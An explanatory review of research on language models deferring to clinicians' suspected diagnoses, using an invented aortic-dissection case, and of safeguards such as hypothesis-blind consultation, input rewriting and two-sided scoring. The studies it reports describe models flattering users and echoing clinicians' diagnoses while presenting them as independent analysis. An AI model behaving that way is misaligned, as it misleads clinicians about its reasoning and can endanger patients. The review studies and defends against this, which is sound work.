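# Blind consultation and independent differential diagnosis as safeguards against AI deference to clinicians

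## Why a stated diagnosis steers the model, and how a safeguard is scored

Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can suggest a diagnosis from a description of a patient. Clinicians who consult one often mention the diagnosis they already suspect, and the model's answer then tends to shift toward it. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a clinician's opinion carries information. Deference is the part of the shift that the clinical evidence does not justify. It occurs even when the model is told to think independently. Safeguards against deference change what information the model receives or when it receives it, add instructions, or repeat the same question several times.

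Such a consultation usually produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Its main use is to keep a dangerous possibility under consideration until a test rules it out. The clinician's hypothesis is the diagnosis, or short list of diagnoses, that the clinician already suspects. A model that only repeats this hypothesis adds nothing new, and the clinician may well mistake its answer for a second opinion.

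The running example is an invented case. A man has sudden, tearing chest pain. His blood pressure differs between the two arms, and his blood has a slightly raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The clinician types these findings into a model and adds, "I think this is a heart attack, agree?" The right answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. Dissection can also raise troponin, and it explains the difference in blood pressure better than a heart attack does. Mistaking it for a heart attack could kill him, because doctors treat heart attacks with blood thinners, which can worsen the bleeding from a torn aorta.

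A model might misdiagnose this patient even without the clinician's sentence. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test of models on real emergency chest-pain cases, reports that in the failures, a single test value decided the diagnosis. The troponin could do that here. Deference is only the additional error that the clinician's sentence causes, so measuring it takes at least two runs of the same case, one with the sentence and one without.

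### Why models go along

The usual explanation is the way models are trained. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the language model toward answers that the predictor scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which these predictors rewarded sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) adds that training a model to be warm or agreeable may increase sycophancy. This explanation is plausible for general-purpose chat models, but neither team tested it on clinical deference. Other parts of training could also contribute. For example, medical text contains many notes in which a senior doctor's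 opinion turns out to be correct.

A speaker's stated authority seems to influence models independently of what the speaker says. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven mostly small or older models the full evidence for 1,035 cases, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented one wrong diagnosis as the view of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbors. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower in the clinician version. Because the two messages differed in more than the source, the team also ran a control on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the speaker. The gap was smaller but remained, with 64.9% accuracy after clinicians' advice and 71.8% after neighbors'. Ping and colleagues found a similar effect in five open-weight models. When users challenged a correct answer, the odds of the model changing its answer were 2.62 times as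 high for a self-described physician as for a layperson.

How much the clinician argues also matters, though two studies appear to conflict on its effect. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) appended one sentence to multiple-choice questions, either a fabricated clinical claim that favored a wrong option or a bare statement that this option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare statement. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that a bare wrong answer overturned 1.2% of GPT-4o's correct decisions, while the same answer with a fabricated rationale overturned 31.2%. But their rationale came with the answer, whereas the fabricated claims in the GPT-5.4 test never named one. The studies also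 differed in models and timing. The most likely explanation is that naming a diagnosis strongly influences the model by itself and that a good argument increases the effect.

"I think this is a heart attack, agree?" is a bare statement from an authority. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, a bare statement from an authority raised GPT-5.4's chance of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 when the statement came from a patient. The clinician would probably not notice this influence. When the source was neutral, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible responses didn't mention the bare statement, and 61% of those had adopted the wrong option. In a consultation, this is called echoing. The model repeats the clinician's diagnoses or proposed next steps in output that it presents as independent analysis.

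### An experiment on 61 hard cases

Multiple-choice tests are convenient, but in an emergency department there is no list of options to choose from. The main measurement of free-form differentials comes from a 2026 study based on 61 Case Records of the New England Journal of Medicine, which are detailed accounts of real, difficult patients with a known final diagnosis. To make test vignettes, the researchers cut each record off before the doctors' reasoning began. They gave the vignettes to 21 configurations of eight models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate configuration. They called the models in December 2025 and January 2026.

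Each configuration produced a ranked differential of three to seven diagnoses, along with recommended next steps, under three conditions:

- **Alone.** The model received only the vignette.
- **Expert input.** The model also received a clinician's differential and next steps, which the researchers had drawn from the published discussion. The correct diagnosis was on the list.
- **Misleading input.** The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from that list without putting anything in its place. They also swapped the next steps for ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose, some of them harmful.

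The model was instructed to do its own analysis and, when clinician input was present, not to mimic it. Each configuration answered every case 20 times in each condition, for 1,220 answers per condition. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the answers after a clinician had checked samples of its judgments.

For the man with chest pain, expert input might be "heart attack, aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism", and misleading input would be the same list without the dissection. This list is a gentler test than the clinician's actual message because it only omits a diagnosis and doesn't claim that one is right. Both count as misleading context, the general term for clinician input that lacks the correct diagnosis or proposes wrong next steps.

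The main outcome was inclusion, the share of answers in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the differential. Expert input raised it in all 21 configurations, by 20.4 points on average. Misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The averages cover a wide spread, as these five show (inclusion in percent):

| Configuration | Alone | Expert input | Misleading input | Loss when misled (points) |
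|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 91.7 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5 | 87.4 | 27.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5 | 95.8 | 65.1 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | 70.5 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9 | 88.1 | 79.1 | none |

The average loss would be much lower, about 3.5 points, without GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the two weakest models in the table. So it is partly true, for this kind of misleading input, that the problem was already fading by the start of 2026.

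The cases were public, so a model may have seen some of them in training, which would make it easier to keep the right diagnosis. The researchers compared cases from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. Still, across the 17 configurations that allowed the comparison, the average loss was about five points larger on the newer cases, so the headline figure may be too low.

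A single case can also go much worse than the average. The same researchers gave GPT-4o unedited notes that clinicians had written about six other vignettes in an earlier trial. For five of the vignettes, some notes missed the diagnosis. These notes did no harm on three of the five, but inclusion of the correct diagnosis fell from 100% to 77.5% on the fourth and from 90% to 2.2% on the fifth.

The 20.4-point gain from expert input also overstates how much the models' reasoning improved. A model that copied the expert list word for word would have scored 100%. Overlap between the models' lists and the clinicians' lists rose along with accuracy, so some of the gain must come from copying. The researchers say their design cannot separate copying from better reasoning.

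### On the list, or at the top of it

Inclusion is a lenient measure. If the model answers the chest-pain question with heart attack first and the correct diagnosis, aortic dissection, fifth, inclusion counts the answer as a full success, even though a hurried clinician looking for confirmation of a heart attack would find it at the top of the list. Top-ranked accuracy, the share of answers that list the correct diagnosis first, would count it as a failure.

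Neither inclusion nor rank is enough on its own. For a condition like dissection, a place anywhere on the list may prompt the scan that confirms it or rules it out, and a model that always ranked this rare, deadly condition first would be wrong most of the time. But inclusion can stay level while the correct diagnosis drops in rank. In the Case Records experiment, inclusion fell significantly in 14 of the 21 configurations, but the share of answers with the correct diagnosis in the top three fell in all 21. That share fell even for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning, which had no drop in inclusion.

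### The recovery fraction

Comparing safeguards across models requires some allowance for how much each model had to lose. The recovery fraction is the part of the accuracy lost to misleading context that a safeguard restores:

R = (M − A) / (B − A)

B is the model's accuracy alone, A is its accuracy under misleading context, and M is its accuracy under the same misleading context with the safeguard. An R of 0 means the safeguard did not change accuracy, and an R of 1 means it restored accuracy to B. A negative R normally means the safeguard lowered accuracy further.

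In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has B = 70.5 and A = 67.3. When the researchers opened the clinician's message with an admission of doubt, inclusion under misleading input was M = 73.0, so R = (73.0 − 67.3) / (70.5 − 67.3) = 5.7 / 3.2, or about 1.8.

Read literally, the safeguard restored 180% of the loss. The model did slightly better than it had alone, possibly because even a list without the answer gives it something to reason against, possibly by luck. But R is this high mostly because the gain is divided by a small loss. With 1,220 answers, a figure near 70% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, before allowing for the similarity among the 20 answers to each case. R would be 2.6 if B were one point lower and 1.4 if it were one point higher. For GPT-4o, which lost far more, the same 5.7-point gain would give an R of 0.19, and a one-point error in B would hardly change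 it.

The choice of cases has the same effect. Misleading input lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7.5 points on the 30 cases published after its training cutoff, but on the 31 older cases its score rose by one point. A safeguard therefore had no loss to recover on the older cases.

R is meaningless when a model loses no accuracy from being misled. Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning included the right diagnosis in 963 of 1,220 answers alone and in 965 when misled. A safeguard that raised the misled count to 975 would be a mild improvement, but its R would be −5. R is therefore worth quoting only alongside B, A and M, and only when the loss is clearly larger than the noise. It also has to be calculated separately for each measure, because the safeguard that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an R of 1.8 on inclusion still left its top-ranked accuracy below the unaided level.

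### Why one score is not enough

A safeguard can easily achieve a recovery fraction of 1 by deleting everything the clinician wrote about the diagnosis before the model sees it. The misled model then becomes the unaided model, so M equals B. The safeguard looks perfect, but it has also removed every correct hypothesis the clinician offered.

A fair evaluation therefore adds a second score for how much of a correct hypothesis's benefit the safeguard preserves. Let E be accuracy with a correct hypothesis and E′ be that accuracy with the safeguard on. The retained benefit is (E′ − B) / (E − B). Deleting the hypothesis scores 1 for recovery and 0 for retained benefit, while doing nothing scores 0 for recovery and 1 for retained benefit.

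The weight given to the second score should depend on how often clinicians are wrong. In the inclusion figures above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gains 3.2 points from deletion when the clinician's list lacks the answer and loses 19.3 points when the list contains it. Deletion would break even only if about 86% of clinicians' lists lacked the answer. For GPT-4o, which is much easier to mislead, the figure is 54%.

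That arithmetic overstates the harm of deletion, however. If the clinician has already listed aortic dissection and the model leaves it out, the clinician still has the diagnosis and mainly loses help in ranking it, which is one more reason to report top-ranked accuracy. A point of inclusion is worth far more when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, because the model may be the last chance to catch it. A safeguard that gives up some retained benefit for a solid recovery can therefore be worthwhile.

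Other researchers have independently arrived at two-sided scoring. Zhu and colleagues report a "correct persuasion gain", the change in accuracy when the clinician is right, and a "wrong persuasion loss", the change when the clinician is wrong. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reserves its top mark for a model that neither gives in nor becomes "unhelpfully rigid". In a follow-up to the Case Records experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B was rigid. Clinicians' arguments moved it off a correct diagnosis only 6.6% of the time, but arguments for the correct diagnosis moved it off a wrong one only 11.9% of the time. GPT-4o almost always agreed, changing its diagnosis 97.0% and 100% of the time respectively.

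### Newer models

Newer versions have since replaced all the models behind the Case Records figures, but later tests do not suggest that the problem has gone away. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added one plausible false claim to medical multiple-choice questions and tested 11 configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning fell from 83.5% to 29.9%, though its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, showed no loss in the Case Records experiment. This difference probably reflects the kind of misleading context more than the model version, because a model can fill in what is missing from an incomplete list, whereas a fabricated fact gives it a reason to choose another answer. A small loss under one kind of misleading context is therefore weak evidence about another. The case of the man with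 chest pain, whose clinician asserts a diagnosis, falls somewhere between an incomplete list and a fabricated fact.

Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, showed more moderate effects. In Zhu and colleagues' test, it answered 80.8% of exam-style questions correctly with no opinion in the prompt. A wrong answer from a "domain specialist" lowered its accuracy to 74.9%, and a right one raised it by 8.8 points. But a right answer from a medical student lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points. The speaker's title apparently affected the model's answers more than the content of the opinion did, and a safeguard that taught the model to distrust everyone would make that error worse.

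Patients can also sway a model's diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues had a simulated patient insist, over three turns, on a wrong diagnosis close to the right one. With extended reasoning turned off, the accuracy of the top-ranked diagnosis fell by about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Three rounds of insistence are more pressure than one remark from a clinician, so these results are not directly comparable with the clinician results.

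Measurements of deference are hard to find for the flagship models of December 2026. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, but it varied how patients express themselves and involved no suggested diagnosis. A model whose diagnoses are unaffected by a patient's style could easily still defer to a consultant's opinion.

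Models' unaided diagnostic accuracy has clearly improved. *KlinikeBench* (2026) reports 90.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra, against 66.4% for GPT-4o on the same test. These results do not show that the newer models resist a wrong suggestion any better. But a model that finds the diagnosis nine times in ten by itself can gain at most ten points from a correct suggestion, so leaving the clinician's hypothesis out of the first question sacrifices much less accuracy than it did with GPT-4o.

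## Asking the model before it sees the clinician's hypothesis

In a hypothesis-blind consultation, the clinician gives the model the case findings without the suspected diagnosis, and the model produces a differential from those findings. The clinician can share the suspected diagnosis later, but it cannot have influenced the differential already on record.

### The blind question

A busy clinician would probably write something like this about the man with chest pain:

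> A man has sudden, tearing chest pain. His blood pressure differs between the two arms and his troponin is slightly raised. I think this is a heart attack. Do you agree?

The blind version gives the same findings and changes the request:

> A man has sudden, tearing chest pain. His blood pressure differs between the two arms and his troponin is slightly raised. List three to seven diagnoses that could explain this, most likely first. For each, give the findings that support it and the findings that count against it or that it does not explain. Then list up to seven next steps.

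Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a format close to this one into a customised version of GPT-4, which 70 clinicians tried on written cases in the winter of 2024–25 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The evidence for and against each diagnosis is probably the most useful part of the answer, because a bare ranking is hard to check. If the model ranks heart attack second and lists the unexplained difference in blood pressure between the arms as evidence against it, the clinician can measure both arms again.

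The clinician then saves the answer word for word before typing anything else, because models sometimes abandon good answers later in the same conversation. Ping and colleagues tested their five open-weight models with false medical claims, either in the opening question or after the model had already answered correctly. The models accepted 2.53% of the claims in opening questions and 6.99% of the later ones. An earlier test on the same question bank found the opposite pattern, so the ratio may not hold for other models. Even so, each later failure in Ping and colleagues' test meant that a model dropped a correct answer. In an example from Manoranjan and colleagues, a patient's belief in "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up, displaced Gemma 3 27B's correct top diagnosis within one turn.

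If the model's first answer is lost, asking the blind question again may also fail to reproduce it. Everett and colleagues noticed that their system could suggest different diagnoses to different clinicians who had entered the same case.

### Withholding, instructing and starting again

People use the phrase "independent AI opinion" for arrangements that protect the model to very different degrees.

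Withholding the hypothesis means keeping it out of everything the model receives, including the question, any attached notes, the software's standing instructions and any stored memory. The model can be blind even when the clinician already has a firm opinion, because software can keep that opinion in a separate field and send the model only the findings. In one arm of the trial, clinicians worked out their own answers and then pasted them into the system with the case, so the AI saw their answers even though it could have given a second opinion without them.

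Software is also more reliable than asking people to paste the right text. Six of the 43 clinicians in that arm departed from the instructions at least once, for example by pasting only the case, which accidentally blinded the model, or by continuing an old conversation, which exposed it to the previous patient's case.

Telling a language model to ignore the clinician's hypothesis leaves the hypothesis in the prompt. The model generates each word from all the text that precedes it, so the hypothesis can affect even the first word of the "independent" analysis. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration" of the clinician's input, but this controls only the order in which the model writes, because it receives the whole message at once. Nothing in the model's design ensures that its analysis matches what it would have written without the hypothesis.

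If a clinician has already told the model their hypothesis, starting a new conversation withholds it only if nothing carries over. Information often does carry over. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all store information about a user across conversations, and Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench* that such assistants usually insert it into the text the model receives at the start of a new one. They tested 18 models on 200 questions where a stored belief could distort a factual answer, and the median failure rate was 97%. That figure should not be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary clinical use, because the team had searched for questions that would trigger the failure and only 17 of them concerned health.

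*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception, ran them through three commercial memory systems, then gave a model the stored memories and asked it the related question. On 398 science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one between 2.6% and 3.7% of the time. When the model had the entire earlier conversation, the rate was only 1.1%, about the same as with no history. The model was therefore slightly more likely to adopt the user's error in a new conversation with stored memories than with the full conversation available. The researchers' explanation is that memory systems keep short snippets of what the user said and lose the discussion that corrected it.

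The effect on these questions was small, but turning memory off is an easy way to avoid it. The clinician should also paste the original findings into the new conversation, because a case summary written in the earlier conversation would probably still reflect the heart attack hypothesis.

### Why withholding restores accuracy but cannot add to it

Withholding the hypothesis has the same effect on the score as deleting it, so its recovery fraction is 1. No experiment is needed to confirm this, because the model receives the same text whether the clinician suspects a heart attack, a dissection or nothing. A safeguard that leaves the hypothesis visible has to be shown to work on each model separately.

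A blind consultation can't be more accurate than the model is unaided, because the question contains only the findings. It will include all of the model's unaided misses, even those where the clinician had the right answer. Safeguards that leave the clinician's list visible don't have this limit, because the list may contain the diagnosis that the model missed.

B is also an average over complete, carefully written cases. Real clinicians choose which findings to report, and one who is thinking about a heart attack may never mention the second arm. The guarantee still holds, but only for the accuracy the model can reach with a poorer description. Clinicians' mistakes may also cluster in cases that are hard for models, and unaided accuracy would then be below average in the cases where a second opinion is needed.

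### What happens when the model is only told to be independent

The Case Records experiment in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that instructing a model to analyse a case independently is not equivalent to withholding the clinician's hypothesis. The experiment reused the trial's standing instructions, which have the model ask clinicians whether they want to share their own assessment "before I begin my independent analysis". Sharing it at that point risks contaminating the analysis. If the clinician does so, the model is supposed to analyse the case first and not mimic what it has been given.

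To see whether it did so, both teams counted how many of the clinician's items turned up in the model's output:

| Test | Overlap counted | Model blind | Clinician's list visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues, Case Records, 21 configurations | At least three diagnoses | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| | At least three next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% |
| Lopez and colleagues, real clinicians' lists, GPT-4o | At least three diagnoses | 8.3% | 79.4% |
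| | At least three next steps | 12.6% | 75.2% |
| Everett and colleagues, 58 encounters, customised GPT-4 | All three diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| | All next steps | 24% | 52% |

The blind column is essential because a model and a doctor who consider the same patient will agree on many things without any influence. Its values vary mostly because the lists differed in length. Expert lists from the Case Records could include six or more diagnoses, so three matches were easy to reach. Clinicians in the trial had to name three, so the model had to reproduce the whole list to get three matches.

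Lopez and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to count the matches. It extracted the differential from the part of the answer labelled as independent analysis, ignoring any joint summary, and compared it with each of the clinician's diagnoses. Synonyms counted as matches, and so did valid broader categories, such as "large-vessel vasculitis" for Takayasu arteritis. Against human labels on 500 items, the matching had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.99, so scoring errors can't explain a rise from 65.8% to 93.5%.

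The next-step figures are less convincing because GPT-5.1 counted any step the model endorsed anywhere in its response. Under the standing instructions, that response also had to include a synthesis combining the two plans and labeling the source of each item. A step the model openly adopted in the synthesis would therefore count as overlap, even though it isn't independent analysis. This may account for some of the rise from 20.3% to 53.8%.

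The effect of showing the expert list also varied widely between models. The average share of the list's diagnoses that appeared in the model's answer rose by 10.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning and by 48.5 points for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-80B.

Everett and colleagues looked for the effect only after a member of the team had noticed suspicious transcripts. They drew 29 encounters at random from each arm, all from the same two cases. In the arm where the AI went first, no clinician had given a list before the AI responded, so they compared the AI's response with the lists of clinicians from the other arm who had seen the same case, which is a sensible baseline for coincidental agreement. GPT-4o judged the matches.

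Complete agreement on diagnoses rose from one of 29 encounters to 14. If the encounters were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, but they came from only two cases and so are not independent. Complete agreement on next steps rose from seven to 15, which is of borderline statistical significance even assuming independence. The result is best read as a small confirmation, on an older model, of the larger experiment.

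A more basic weakness of overlap as a measure is that the model may be right to agree. If the clinician's list contains aortic dissection and the model adds dissection after reading it, overlap rises, but the patient is also more likely to get a scan. In the trial's cases, GPT-4o almost always found the right diagnosis on its own, so most of the diagnoses it took from clinicians must have been other ones. These can still do harm because a differential has limited room. If three of five places go to diagnoses the clinician already had in mind, only two are left for new ones.

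Measuring overlap with harmful next steps avoids part of this problem, because a model has no good reason to agree with them. Showing GPT-4o the misleading input raised its overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 percentage points. The rise was 15.5 points for GPT-5 without reasoning and at most 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The instruction to be independent therefore worked almost perfectly on Gemini 3 Pro and hardly at all on GPT-4o, and a clinician cannot tell which kind of model is answering.

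A related result suggests that changing the input works better than adding instructions. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 models and found that all were less accurate on cases retold in patients' own voices than on the same facts in clinical language. Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice helped some of them very little, but those models reasoned better when they first rewrote the account as a clinician would and then worked from that version. This is only an analogy, because a patient's way of speaking is a different influence from a doctor's stated diagnosis.

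Lopez and colleagues conclude more broadly from their overlap data that echoing occurs even in workflows "engineered to sequester clinician and AI reasoning into parallel streams", and they warn that no workflow is safe, however independent it is said to be. This goes too far, because their workflow separated the two streams only by instruction, and the clinician's list was in the model's input throughout. The warning is reasonable for the moment when the two opinions are brought together, but the data are not evidence against an answer the model gave before then. In fact, for models that defer easily, the same researchers recommend getting the AI's differential before entering any human reasoning.

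### Blinding in radiology and forensic science

European breast screening is already a large programme of second opinions in which blinding is an option. Two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms, and a third may decide when they disagree. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, which found 616 cancers. The second reader, who did not know the first reader's decisions, recalled another 612 women. Tests found 82 more cancers in this group and no cancer in the other 530 women.

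Those numbers show the value of a second reader, but not the value of blinding. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* provides better evidence on blinding, using data on 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader recalled a woman, second readers were more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. This looks very much like human deference. With blinded second readers, the centres recalled fewer women overall, and 22.1% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. There was no clear difference in how many cancers the centres detected.

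So the measured benefit was a modest reduction in false alarms, probably because a third reader arbitrated every disagreement at these centres. When the second reader simply went along with a recall, it skipped that check. Much of the value of a blind opinion from a model may similarly depend on what the clinician does about a disagreement. Screening practice also varies considerably. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting software lets second readers unblind themselves, and European guidelines make no recommendation for or against blinding.

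Forensic scientists reached the same idea after some errors. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints when they believed the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Investigators found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, and *Biased and Biasing* recounts that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order partly because of that finding.

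Such cases led to a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence before learning anything about the suspect. For example, a handwriting expert looks at the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that also sets the order in which the examiner receives the remaining information, starting with what is objective, relevant and unlikely to bias the examiner. In the chest-pain case, the blood pressure readings and the troponin result would come well before the clinician's opinion.

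A clinician who has already asked the model a leading question can still get a blind answer by starting a new conversation with memory turned off. This is an advantage over human examiners, who can't unlearn a confession once they have heard about it.

The forensic precedent also has a limit that applies in the clinic. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it remains unclear how investigators could follow the expanded method at an actual crime scene. A fingerprint examiner receives evidence someone else collected, but an investigator has to decide what to collect, usually guided by some idea of what happened. A doctor at the bedside is in the investigator's position. If the doctor suspects a heart attack and so doesn't have blood pressure measured in the second arm, even a blind question will lack the finding that points to dissection.

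### Direct comparisons of blind and sighted models

Experiments that run the same cases with and without a clinician's opinion directly test how blinding affects the model by itself. The Case Records experiment did this, as did Zhu and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5 with specialists' opinions. In both, models that saw the opinion tended to do better than blind ones when the clinician was right and worse when the clinician was wrong.

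Those experiments fixed in advance whether the clinician was right. A more natural comparison is possible with the unedited clinicians' notes from the trial, which contain 92 lists for six cases. Lopez and colleagues classed 25 of the lists as misleading because the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it were both missing. GPT-4o answered 20 times for each list, with and without seeing it. Adding up their case-by-case counts gives the following inclusion rates:

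| Clinicians' lists | Model blind | Model sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 misleading lists | 482 of 500 (96.4%) | 306 of 500 (61.2%) |
| 67 other lists | 1,330 of 1,340 (99.3%) | 1,338 of 1,340 (99.9%) |
| All 92 lists | 1,812 of 1,840 (98.5%) | 1,644 of 1,840 (89.3%) |

In the trial, the model did better overall without seeing the clinicians' lists, although only 27% of them were misleading. On the Case Records, clinicians would have had to be wrong 54% of the time before withholding their lists helped the same model. The results differ because GPT-4o could already solve the trial's cases, so good lists added almost nothing while misleading ones could do a lot of harm. Blind consultation should therefore become more attractive as models improve, at least on cases they can usually solve alone.

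The evidence behind the table is thin, however, because it comes from one old, easily swayed model, and a single case accounts for 158 of the 176 correct answers lost on the misleading lists. A newer model would probably lose fewer correct answers.

The existing evidence doesn't settle whether blinding the model helps the clinician reach the right diagnosis. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared an AI that went first with one that went second and saw the clinician's answers. Overall scores did not differ significantly. But clinicians in the AI-first arm saw the AI's output before forming their own view, so the arms differed in what the clinician had seen as well as in what the model had seen.

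No known trial has randomized whether the model sees a hypothesis that the clinician has already recorded. Such a trial would need only a small change to the existing second-opinion arm. For half of the participants, the software would send the model the case without the clinician's answers.

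## Removing hypotheses hidden in the patient's record and the question

A clinician can leave out "I think this is a heart attack" and still pass the hypothesis to the model by pasting text from the patient's record. Suppose an urgent care clinic suspected a heart attack and sent the man with chest pain to hospital. The suspicion could then reach the model in six ways:

| Route | In the running case | Can it be deleted? |
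|---|---|---|
| Referral reason | "Transferred for heart attack" | Yes, leaving "transferred with chest pain" |
| Problem list | "Heart attack", added an hour ago | Yes, but older, confirmed diagnoses should stay |
| Earlier note | "Troponin raised, consistent with heart attack" | Only the second half |
| Indication on a test order | "Chest X-ray: heart attack, check for fluid on the lungs" | Yes, but the X-ray report may still reflect it |
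| Wording of the question | "Agree?" | Yes |
| Choice of findings | Nobody recorded the blood pressure in the second arm | No |

Some hypotheses leave traces in the record even after they are deleted. A radiologist who was asked about fluid on the lungs may describe the lungs in detail and say little about the width of the aorta. Treatment can also reveal the hypothesis. If the clinic has already given a patient blood thinners, the model can guess the suspected diagnosis, but nobody should hide a treatment that could be harming the patient.

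The wording of the question is the easiest to fix, because the clinician can ask a blind question instead. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, contrasts asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition with asking which drug would be best. Denials also need rewording, because "I don't think it's a dissection" could lower accuracy as much as "I think it's a heart attack". In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini open-ended exam questions and added a user's belief that contradicted the model's usual answer, for example that the answer should not be leukaemia. Accuracy fell from 59.9% to 49.2%.

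Selective reporting is the hardest to deal with because there is no phrase to remove. A record with the blood pressure from only one arm looks complete. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from emergency department records, notes more generally that records leave out much of what staff saw. Missing findings can reduce accuracy as much as a misleading opinion. On the same exam questions, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell to 51.3% without test results and vital signs, and to 38.0% without the history of symptoms. Rewriting the text cannot restore missing findings. Staff could record them on a fixed form, with fields for blood pressure in both arms for every patient with chest pain, but they would have to fill it in before the consultation.

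### Rewriting the case before the model answers

Clinicians are unlikely to edit a long record by hand, so the obvious solution is to have a model do it. In the simplest version, a first model separates clinical findings from opinions and social pressure. Software then sends only the findings to a second model, which gives the differential. The first model might receive this:

> Transferred for heart attack. Sudden, tearing chest pain. Blood pressure differs between the arms, probably a cuff error. Troponin slightly raised, consistent with heart attack. The consultant agrees. Please confirm so we can start blood thinners.

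The second model would receive this:

> The patient has sudden, tearing chest pain, different blood pressures in the two arms, and slightly raised troponin. List three to seven diagnoses that could explain this, most likely first.

If the first model removes the hypotheses well, the second is as blind as in a consultation where nobody mentioned a heart attack. But "probably a cuff error" shows why this is difficult. The phrase is evidence if a nurse repeated the measurement with another cuff and the difference disappeared, but if the writer was guessing, it is an opinion that explains away the most important finding. The first model also reads the hypothesis, so it may drop a finding that doesn't fit. A second check can catch some of these omissions. Li and colleagues, for example, had a model extract the facts from each original message and compare them with the rewritten version.

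It seems to help if one model rewrites the user's message before another answers it. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) turned users' statements into questions for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sycophancy fell most when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. It fell less when the answering model rewrote the statement itself, with the original still in view, but this still worked better than an instruction not to be sycophantic. The study used 40 debatable questions with no clear answer and had other models score the replies, so it doesn't directly measure diagnostic accuracy. A rewritten question can also still name the suspected diagnosis.

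### VIPER: filtering within a single answer

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested VIPER, a filter for questions about medical images. The model first writes down the objective findings, leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and other people's opinions. In the same response, it then answers as a medical expert who must cite those findings. Because the original message stays in the model's input, VIPER is closer to telling the model to ignore the hypothesis than to withholding it.

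The benchmark contains 4,995 multiple-choice questions about pathology slides and scans. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly at first and then got wrong under pressure, such as a rebuke from a senior expert or a claim that other doctors disagreed. They scored each safeguard by its resistance rate, the share of these failures that it turned back into correct answers. Unlike the recovery fraction, this rate doesn't subtract correct answers that the safeguard turns into wrong ones.

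VIPER's resistance rate averaged 40.6% across 16 models, most of them small or old by the standards of 2026. The average was 35.8% when the models were told to act as a confident expert, 24.9% when they were told to focus on the image, and 24.5% when they were asked to reason step by step. For GPT-4o, the rate was 69.4% with VIPER and 57.1% with the expert role.

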